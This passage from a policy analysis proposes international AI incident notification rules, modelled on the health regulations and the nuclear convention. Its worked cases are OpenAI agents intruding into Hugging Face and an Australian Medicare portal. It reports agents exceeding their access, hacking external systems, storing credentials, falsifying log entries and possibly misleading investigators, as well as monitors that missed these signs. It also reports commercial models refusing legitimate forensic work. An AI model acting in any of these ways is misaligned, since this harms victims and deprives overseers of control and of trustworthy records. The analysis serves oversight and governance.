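Bhadelia and her co-authors run BEACON, a Boston University programme that collects early reports of disease. In March and April it had picked up four other clusters in the region that looked like haemorrhagic fever. Each time investigators went out, the first tests were negative or the results never became public, and nobody publicly confirmed a cause. In the Burundi cluster, 35 people fell ill and five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. Bhadelia and her colleagues object that nobody seems to have been responsible for following up cases that the usual tests couldn't explain. They do not claim that these clusters belonged to the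 Bundibugyo outbreak, and they accept that most such events turn out to be common diseases.

In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, Nuzzo (2026) argues that gaps in the science did not hold back the response, because researchers had known of Bundibugyo for almost two decades and tests for it existed. She recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses, and regional laboratories that can sequence whatever those tests cannot identify. MSF Access adds that a test is of little use without trained staff, sample transport and quick results. WHO reports that local testing machines have since cut the wait for results sharply, but they arrived only after the outbreak was declared.

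### Unofficial reports and the duty to answer

The social media posts of 5 May show why the health rules let WHO act on more than government notices. Article 9 of the IHR allows WHO to use reports from any other source, including the press, hospitals, charities and other states. WHO must assess each report. Before acting on it, WHO must also consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to have the report verified.

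Article 10 sets out what happens next:

1. WHO asks the state to verify the report.
2. Within 24 hours the state sends a first reply or an acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the danger.
4. If the state declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

Under Article 9, a state that finds evidence of a danger outside its territory, such as an imported case, should also inform WHO within 24 hours where practicable. Uganda was in that position in May, when it confirmed its imported case on the same day that the DRC's laboratory identified the species.

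These articles reduced governments' control over the first alarm. Under the older rules WHO depended on official notifications, so a government could keep an outbreak out of the official record by not reporting it. Now a credible report from anyone can oblige the government to reply. But Articles 9 and 10 were already in force during the months when the outbreak in Guinea went undetected, and WHO can't ask a state to verify a suspicion that nobody has raised. A prompt reply can also be wrong. If Muyembe's dates are right, the DRC could have answered WHO within hours on 5 May and truthfully reported that the Ebola tests were negative.

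The 2024 amendments kept the 24-hour limit and focused more on capacity. Each state must now have a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. The revised list of required capacities includes laboratory diagnosis and sample referral at the level between local clinics and the national ministry. This addresses the problem in Bunia more directly than a shorter deadline would have.

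### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

The table shows the sequence of events at the two companies. Its sources are OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission | Those who later lead the response do not grasp its significance |
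| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | They take the service offline and rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion by AI agents | It contains the intrusion but cannot tell whose model is responsible |
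| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI | Staff investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | They find that they are investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself through a combination of warnings from its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours, a job that it estimates would usually take days. Commercial models refused much of this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. These models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while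 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

None of this revealed who had built the intruder. That emerged almost by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its own evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account the agents had used for storage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its models were responsible. The exchange came nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and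 seven days after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI went public the next day, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI did not mention the signs in May, June and early July or the part that Hugging Face's evidence played in making the link. A week later, Forlini wrote that it was still unknown when OpenAI had recognised its own models. In its August report, OpenAI filled most of these gaps and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A quick first statement will usually be incomplete, and waiting for a complete one would have been worse. But an incident body could not treat such a statement as verification.

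OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. Better alarms would also address only part of the problem, because alarms had already gone off on 27 June and 5 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responding to the July alarm did not know how significant the agents' messages were, even though another team had seen some of that activity in May. Unlike the Bunia laboratory, which lacked the right test, OpenAI had relevant information, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

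### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done, although no law required it to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe in unusual detail the terms they worked under, which are informative for anyone designing a compulsory investigation.

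The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the signs in May and the week in which it failed to recognise its agents. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how well the company responded. The researchers therefore could not establish why recognition took so long, which is the most important question for detection, and the only account of the delay is OpenAI's own.

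The investigators interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The records were so long that the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. That model had taken part in the intrusion, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

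OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They accepted no fee. They admit, however, that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A compulsory investigation would remove much of that pressure.

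METR has proposed more regular arrangements, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log all incidents of this kind, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read full records, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. In an emergency, the early investigations are the useful ones, because responders can look for causes in the agent's training later but need to know on the first day whether it is still running and who else it has reached.

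### What detection would require

These cases suggest several requirements for an AI regime. The requirements are based on one outbreak, one well-documented incident and an analogy between them. The time limits below are placeholders.

The most urgent need is a way to identify the developer of an agent involved in an incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the evidence for days, and no office existed to combine them. A victim could send a short list of traces (server names, accounts, stolen credentials and times) through its national contact point to the incident body, which would pass it to the states where the main developers are based. Those states would require the developers to search their records and answer. Neither side would have to hand over its full logs at this stage.

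Matching queries have weaknesses. Intruders could pose as victims to find out what investigators know, so the incident body should accept queries only from contact points. Intruders could also plant another company's server name, so investigators should not treat one match as proof. In July, three kinds of evidence agreed. If someone is running their own copy of a model with published weights, the developer will have no record to search.

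A developer's "no" may also mislead, as the negative test in Bunia did. If asked on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have said in good faith that it knew of no involvement. The developer should therefore say which systems it searched and whether the search covered internal tests. If the search was narrow, the query would stay open.

All of this depends on the records still existing. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it preserved the old storage, but the rebuild cleared the agents' messages from the live system. Repairs can easily destroy evidence, so responders should copy the records first wherever the delay is safe. Developers would also need to keep logs for longer than a single incident lasts. OpenAI traced the first unexpected file that agents wrote to 20 April, almost 12 weeks before they reached Hugging Face's production systems, so keeping logs for at least six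 months seems sensible.

The logs must be reliable too. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined. The cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most records also omitted some activity and lacked exact times for individual actions. A useful standard would require a time for every action and a copy of the log in a system that the agents cannot alter. Such a standard would not by itself give affected states access to the logs.

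Victims and outsiders need somewhere to report incidents. Hugging Face told the police and published a blog post, and OpenAI learned of the intrusion from that post. OpenAI might have missed a post from a smaller victim. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners depended on OpenAI to tell them about it. The incident body should therefore accept reports from victims, researchers, journalists and company staff, as WHO can under Article 9.

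The incident body would also need a right to verify the reports it receives. Under Article 10 of the International Health Regulations, WHO asks the state where the event is reportedly happening. For an AI incident, the body should ask the affected state and the developer's home state at the same time, because the home state has jurisdiction over the developer's records. A fast intrusion probably allows no more than 24 hours for the first reply. If a state did not answer, the body could warn other states and mark the report as unverified. Governments may resist this because a false report could damage a company within hours. Sending the warning confidentially to states' contact points would reduce that risk.

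Finally, monitoring has to pick up failures that nobody has listed in advance. Hugging Face found the intrusion by looking for unusual combinations of events, and did not need to know which model it was facing. Broad monitoring produces more false alarms, so somebody must have time to examine them. OpenAI observed that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so one team should see both kinds of alert. The incident body should keep a list of unexplained serious incidents and set a date to review each one. This would partly address the problem Bhadelia and colleagues found in the four unexplained clusters.

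### The worked case from day 0 to day 4

On day 0 the agent has reached 10 organisations and no victim knows. Only the developer in State A has a chance of noticing. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the developer in State A met that standard and ran the agent only on its own servers, the incident could end on the first day. The rest of the case assumes that the monitoring failed or that the person who received the alert misread it.

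On day 2, staff at a hospital in State B notice a fault, and 20 organisations are affected. The staff will want to restore the hospital's systems from backups first, which may erase traces of the incident. The national cyber response team should copy the logs before the systems are restored, unless the delay would endanger patients. The team could analyse the logs with an AI model it had already approved to run on its own computers. This would keep patient data in the country and prevent an AI provider from refusing the work.

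State B then sends its notice, "cause unknown, possibly AI", with a matching query. State B does not know that the agent came from State A, so the incident body forwards the query to every state with a major developer. States C and D receive the same traces and search their own hospitals' systems for them. A security researcher in State C who has noticed odd traffic can report it directly to the incident body, even if that state's government has seen nothing.

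With a 24-hour limit, the answer arrives by day 3, when about 28 organisations are affected. Without the query, the developer recognises its agent on day 4, at 40. The saving of 12 organisations looks small, but the same one-day gain saves more the longer an intrusion runs. The worked case is also optimistic about the developer. If recognition took nine days, as it did at OpenAI when counted from the first access to production systems, the number would be

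N(9) = 10 × 2^(9/2) ≈ 226

The query could fail if, for example, the developer searched its customers' activity but overlooked an internal test. State B would see from the answer what the search had left out, and could ask again as soon as States C and D supplied new traces.

Once the developer recognises its agent, on day 3 or day 4, it should stop the agent at once and keep the records and the exact version of the model. Locking the model away, as OpenAI did, is a sensible precaution, but investigators would need supervised access to test whether the agent would do the same again.

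## Notifying governments in time and protecting those who report

When a developer learns that its AI system has caused harm in another country, somebody has to tell that country's government. In 2026 OpenAI took 83 days to inform Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government health portal, and it sent the message to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A short deadline could have cut the delay by about four weeks, but the other eight weeks or so passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in.

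### The chain in the health rules

Annex 1 of the IHR gives national authorities 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. If they conclude that it may be a public health emergency of international concern, Article 6 gives the state another 24 hours to notify WHO. The notice must also list any health measures the state has already taken, according to the amended text published by the Council of the European Union. Assessment and notification can therefore take 72 hours after a report reaches the national authorities.

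Notices go through a National IHR Focal Point, which must be "accessible at all times", and WHO keeps matching contact points. Article 4, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires states to keep their contact details up to date and confirm them every year. WHO shares these details with all states. Within its own country, the focal point collects information from hospitals, border posts and other departments and passes messages back to them.

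The 24-hour limit for notification starts only when the assessment ends, so a country can meet it and still report late. In May 2026 the DRC notified WHO one day after a field team finished its investigation, but nine days after WHO's local office first learned of the deaths. The limits are also too long for AI incidents. An intrusion that doubles every two days grows by a factor of about 2.8 in 72 hours.

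### Deadlines for nuclear accidents and AI incidents

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state where an accident happens to "forthwith notify" any states the radiation has reached or may reach, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also promptly send them information that helps limit the damage. The duty applies as soon as a dangerous release across a border is possible, so a government can't wait for confirmed harm. The convention sets no deadline in hours, which leaves room for argument about what counts as prompt but also means governments can't delay notification until a fixed period runs out.

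Most of the AI rules set a specific deadline for reporting. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers between two and 15 days, depending on the type of harm, but the AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay". In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) give the deadlines in the American state laws and find that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definitions in those laws.

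The US federal demand is newer and much vaguer. It followed a self-report by Anthropic, which told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

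A day later the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded with a statement that all AI companies had to disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the move a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

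| Regime | Who notifies whom | Time limit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health rules (IHR) | State to WHO | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | Binding |
| Nuclear convention, 1986 | State of the accident to states at risk, directly or through the IAEA | "Forthwith" | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Developer to the European AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
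| California, SB 53 | Developer to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developer to the state | 72 hours | Binding from 2027 |
| US federal demand, October 2026 | Developer to the federal government | "Immediately" | The task force calls it mandatory but has named no penalty |

The European code sensibly sets the shortest reporting deadlines for incidents where a fast response can still limit the damage, such as a failing power grid. Its five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach is harder to justify, because an intrusion can spread at least as fast as a power failure.

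### Notices that stop at the border

In every AI regime in the table, a company reports to a public authority that has no stated duty to warn other countries. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, likewise defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body, without a duty to warn other countries. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will be a partial exception, since national authorities will have to notify the European Commission of serious incidents, but those notices stay inside the EU.

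This gap would matter even if every company reported on time. If a US developer told Washington within an hour that its agent had entered a hospital network in another country, the other country's government would have no right to be told. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the planned US reporting system, is designing it to warn the federal government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and officials who treat the reports as national security information may be reluctant to share them abroad.

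The health rules and the nuclear convention place the duty to notify on states. But companies hold most of the information about AI incidents, so an international regime needs to require developers to report incidents and their home states to make sure that affected states are told.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

The Medicare case shows what happens without either duty. Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

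In November, the responsible minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that document much of the response. The table draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the sequence from those papers, and on Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Dates are in Australian time. The breach happened on 18 June in US time, so many reports put 84 days between the breach and the notice.

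| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia find the email in a daily check | 84 |
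| 14 September | After the weekend, staff begin to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, and the national cyber agency learns of it | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

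The direct harm was small. Government ministers said that the agent had accessed no personal information and that the data were not particularly sensitive. They closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The delay caused much of the anger. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable.

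### How much of the delay was OpenAI's

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the Australian government for the other 14. For 54 days, OpenAI's security team had no record of the breach, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. For the next 29 days, the team had a record of the incident but did not tell Australia.

OpenAI has explained only the second period in detail. In its apology, which SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) dates to 29 September, the company admitted, according to Fischer and Presta, that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Its wish to be accurate is understandable, since the review covered several Australian departments and an early report might have been wrong. But the portal remained vulnerable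 during those 29 days, and the Australians could not look for other intruders who might be using the same flaw.

None of the existing rules required OpenAI to notify Australia, but any of their deadlines would have brought notice sooner if it had applied. Counting from 12 August, a 24-hour limit would have required notice by 13 August, the 72-hour limit by 15 August and the European five-day limit by 17 August. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email arrived.

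The government's delay began when OpenAI emailed a mailbox for the public instead of contacting the government directly, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the message. The agency had a security centre that worked around the clock, but the email didn't go there. A contact point would have cost very little, because the centre's staff were already on duty.

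The wording of OpenAI's email may also have caused delay. The email described a "security vulnerability" that one of the company's models had identified, much as an outside researcher would report a bug. It did say that the model had read internal program files and created a test file on the server. It also offered a briefing, but the technical briefing took place 12 days later, and Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. If the email had opened by clearly stating that an AI agent had broken into a government system, it might have reached her office sooner.

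The government used some of its 14 days well. Staff had to confirm the flaw existed before alarming the rest of the government, and announcing it before securing the portal would have invited attacks. The nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator are harder to defend. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests the two sides had not agreed on when to go public. Albanese's inquiry is to examine why Australian agencies never detected the intrusion themselves.

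Other companies also discovered incidents late. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before detection. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Shorter deadlines help when a company delays disclosure, as Google did, but detecting incidents like the Philadelphia tip sooner takes better monitoring and regular searches of old records.

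### Travel bans and Article 43

Article 43 of the IHR is meant to limit the loss of trade and visitors that can follow a report. It lets a state go further than WHO's advice only if the measure is based on scientific principles and available evidence, and is no more restrictive of traffic or intrusive to people than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. A state whose measure significantly interferes with traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

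During the West Africa Ebola epidemic, WHO advised in August 2014 against general bans on travel or trade. An independent panel that WHO set up to assess its response found in 2015 that nearly a quarter of member states, which would be somewhat under 50 countries, had nonetheless adopted travel bans or other measures that went beyond the advice.

Governments again restricted travel in 2026. Within days of the emergency declaration on 17 May, the United States banned entry by travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, although the declaration concerned an outbreak only in the DRC and Uganda. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of all three countries for 90 days and linked this to the football World Cup. *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the legal researcher Reza Khabook, argues that such blanket bans fit badly with Article 43 because they are based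 more on nationality than on exposure to the virus. Khabook also cites research showing that travel restrictions in earlier outbreaks delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it.

A short travel ban can sometimes make sense for the country that imposes it, because delaying the disease's arrival gives hospitals time to prepare. But the ban harms the country that reported the outbreak and may discourage others from reporting. Article 43 cannot solve this problem while nobody can enforce it.

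### Whether punishment deters reporting

Khabook and many others believe that bans discourage governments from reporting outbreaks, which is plausible but only partly supported by the evidence. MSF traced governments' reluctance in 2014 partly to fear of losing visitors and investors. But the 2026 outbreak does not fit the theory well. The DRC and Uganda could expect bans after 2014, and both still reported promptly once they had a laboratory result. They may have thought that an Ebola outbreak would become public anyway, or that they needed the foreign help that follows a notification. Nobody can count the outbreaks that governments kept quiet, so the known cases also make states look more honest than they are.

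Aviation provides better evidence. In the United States, anyone can send a confidential report of a near miss to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. *AI incident reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people attribute the scheme's success to its being confidential and non-punitive. Aviation workers who report within ten days of an event, or of learning about it, typically receive limited immunity, which does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

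Denmark's experience is closer to a before-and-after test. A 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Naviair, the national air traffic service, says it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protection alone. The result suggests that protecting people who report works well when combined with a penalty for those who don't. But this evidence concerns individual controllers, and companies with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently.

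On AI, companies and officials have so far only exchanged signals. Anthropic reported its own incidents in October and received a public warning addressed to the whole industry. By mid-November, the task force was telling agencies that their usual standards for regulatory action might discourage information sharing, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post from the software company Emergent. This shows that officials were worried about deterring reports, but not that any company had withheld one.

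### What a developer risks by reporting

A useful incident report also helps anyone suing or prosecuting the company. Hoefer points out that it may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. In Australia, the inquiry into the Medicare breach is to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies may conclude that an incomplete report is dangerous and wait until theirs is complete, as OpenAI did with Australia.

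Some legal risks are smaller than companies may fear. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent acts without instructions, it is hard to identify such a person. A safe harbour from that law would therefore give companies little protection they do not already have. Civil lawsuits and the criminal law of other countries are more serious concerns.

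A government might also ban the product, which would be the closest AI counterpart to a travel ban. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data for about four weeks after a software fault exposed some users' information. The authority had other reasons too, including how OpenAI collected its training data. Suspending one product can be justified if it is still dangerous, but banning all products from the same company or country would punish disclosure without making anyone safer.

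Investors are another source of pressure, both to withhold bad news and to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed its test incidents in the same month that it filed for a stock market listing, when bad news could have been especially expensive. But a company that sells shares also has to disclose important risks to buyers. There is no good measurement of how incident reports affect AI companies' share prices.

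### Safe harbours and the objection from negligence

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends one for developers who are reluctant to share information that increases their legal exposure. It also describes a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

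A 2015 US law already gives companies limited protection in cyber security. It shields them from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats, but is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that the White House task force discussed on 12 November how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It describes no new legal protection. Emergent goes further and reports that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, though agencies could decline to follow this advice.

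The main objection is that a safe harbour protects negligence. If a company can escape the consequences of a careless test by sending an email in time, it has less reason to test carefully. A simple model shows how the two concerns relate. Let L be what an incident would cost the company in fines, lawsuits and lost business once it is known. Let s be the share of that cost that a safe harbour removes, p the probability that someone else exposes the incident if the company stays silent, and F an extra penalty for concealment. A company that cares only about money reports if

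(1 − s)L < p(L + F)

Suppose that L is $100 million, p is 30% and F is $50 million. The expected cost of silence is then $45 million, so the safe harbour must remove more than 55% of L for the company to report. If F rises to $250 million, the expected cost of silence is $105 million and the company reports without any safe harbour. But if p is only 10%, the expected cost of silence is $35 million even with the higher penalty, and the safe harbour must remove more than 65% of L.

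These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out conscience and reputation, but it is still useful. A concealment penalty encourages reporting without weakening the incentive to be careful, so it should come first. It works badly where outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident, as with the Medicare breach, which no Australian agency had noticed. Some protection for those who report is therefore hard to do without, at least for near misses and intrusions that leave few traces.

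The protection can be narrow. Authorities could agree not to use the notice itself as evidence against the company but remain free to use anything they found by other means. Victims would keep their right to compensation. A company would lose the protection if it had intended the harm, left out facts it knew or missed the deadline. An opinion article in Independent Australia similarly distinguishes responsible reporting from concealment. It also suggests giving regulators full confidential reports and the public standardised summaries.

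NASA can promise confidentiality to pilots who report incidents because another agency regulates them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a central design question. An international incident body with no power to impose fines would be well placed to receive candid notices, but its promise of confidentiality would mean little if member states could use the same notices as evidence in court. A safe harbour granted by one state does not bind the courts of another, so the states would have to agree on the protection together. This could be one of the hardest points to negotiate, because Australia, for example, might reasonably refuse to give up a prosecution to encourage candour from an American company.

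Employees need protection too, because they may know of an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 already protects certain staff who raise serious safety concerns. An international regime could require each state to forbid retaliation against anyone who reports to the incident body in good faith, even if the report is mistaken.

### A draft rule for giving notice

The proposal below combines the health rules' contact points with the nuclear convention's duty to warn. It rests on analogy and one well-documented case, and its time limits are placeholders.

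1. **Developer's notice.** Within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that its system caused a reportable event, the developer notifies its home state, the incident body and every affected state it can identify, all at the same time.
2. **Home state's duty.** The home state checks at once that the affected states have received the warning, and sends it itself if they have not.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The contact point in each affected state replies within an hour. If it does not, the incident body telephones.
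4. **Updates.** The developer corrects the first notice as it learns more, and may withdraw it without penalty if the suspicion proves wrong.
5. **Protection.** States do not use a timely and honest notice as evidence against those who sent it, and they penalise deliberate concealment.

If the deadline for notification runs from when a company first suspects an incident, a slow assessment cannot delay it, as it can under Article 6 of the health rules. This will produce some false alarms, so companies must be able to withdraw a notice. The first notice need only state that an AI system may be responsible, which organisations it has reached, whether it is still running and whom to call.

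The directory of contact points has to be open to developers, because a list that only governments can see would not have helped OpenAI's security team. Intruders could then use it to send false notices, so each contact point would have to confirm a sender's identity before acting on a message. The incident body should also test the contact points without warning, including at night and at weekends. OpenAI's email arrived before three in the morning on a Thursday, and serious checking began the following Monday.

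Some governments will object to the simultaneous notice. A home state may want to be told first, especially if the incident reveals something about its most advanced systems. It could ask the developer to leave technical details out of the notice sent abroad, but it should not be able to hold the notice back. States will probably insist on an exemption for events involving military systems. The nuclear convention offers only a partial answer, because it allows but does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

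### The worked case on days 5 and 19

In the worked case, the developer in State A recognises its agent on day 4, when 40 organisations are affected. We assume that State B has not sent a query and that the developer can't stop the spread alone because copies of the agent are running on other people's computers. We also assume that each deadline applies to the event and that the developer uses all the time allowed.

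| Deadline after recognition | Day of notice | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, as in the draft rule | 5 | About 57 |
| 2 days, EU code for critical infrastructure | 6 | 80 |
| 72 hours, New York and Illinois | 7 | About 113 |
| 5 days, EU code for a cybersecurity breach | 9 | About 226 |
| 15 days, California | 19 | About 7,200 |

The first and last figures come from

N(5) = 10 × 2^(5/2) ≈ 57
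N(19) = 10 × 2^(19/2) ≈ 7,241

If the number of affected organisations doubles every two days, delaying notice by 14 days, to day 19, allows seven more doublings, so 128 times as many organisations would be affected when the notice arrives. Growth would probably not continue at that rate for so long, and a notice on day 19 might only reach people who already knew.

A notice sent on time can still be read or passed on too late. If State B's contact point leaves the message unread for 36 hours, as Services Australia did, the number rises from 57 to about 95. If the message takes nine days to reach the national cyber coordinator, the number is 1,280.

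If the agent ran only on the developer's servers, the developer could stop it on day 4 and the total would stay at 40. The notice would still be urgent, because those 40 organisations would have to replace stolen passwords and look for anything the agent had left behind. Hospitals in States C and D would also have to fix the same flaw before somebody else used it.

State B might respond by blocking the developer's products. Under a rule modelled on Article 43, it would have to tell the incident body within 48 hours, give its evidence and show that a narrower measure would not have been enough. It could probably justify blocking the agent involved until the developer had fixed the fault. A ban on all software from State A would be much harder to defend, and it could make the next developer that finds its agent in a foreign hospital less willing to report it.

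## Declaring an international emergency: who decides and on what test

WHO declared an emergency over Ebola 138 days after notification in 2014 and three days after notification in 2026. The legal test was the same both times, but in 2026 WHO's leaders were more willing to act before they had full evidence. Even three days would be slow for AI, so an incident body needs a quicker procedure and a clear standard for how sure it must be before declaring an emergency.

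### The test and the procedure

Article 1 of the IHR defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, and it covers a risk of spread as well as spread that has already happened. Many outbreaks could meet it, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies it.

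Article 12 sets out the procedure:

1. The Director-General forms a preliminary view that an emergency is occurring.
2. The Director-General consults the state where the event is happening.
3. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue.
4. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The state may put its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed.
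5. The Director-General makes the final decision.

The affected state therefore has a right to be heard but no veto. The Director-General also picks the committee's members for each event from a roster of experts, and at least one should be someone the affected state nominated.

### Why it took 138 days in 2014

The earliest known proposal to declare an emergency dates from 4 June 2014, 73 days after the notification. Another 65 days passed before WHO declared one.

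Confidence that the outbreak would stay small explains much of the delay in the first period. Before 2014 the largest Ebola outbreak on record had infected 425 people, and all the others had died out or responded to basic control measures. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), led by Barbara Stocking, found that governments ignored warnings partly because earlier outbreaks had been small. Some WHO staff were alarmed much sooner. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders, according to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained and CBS News described in *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

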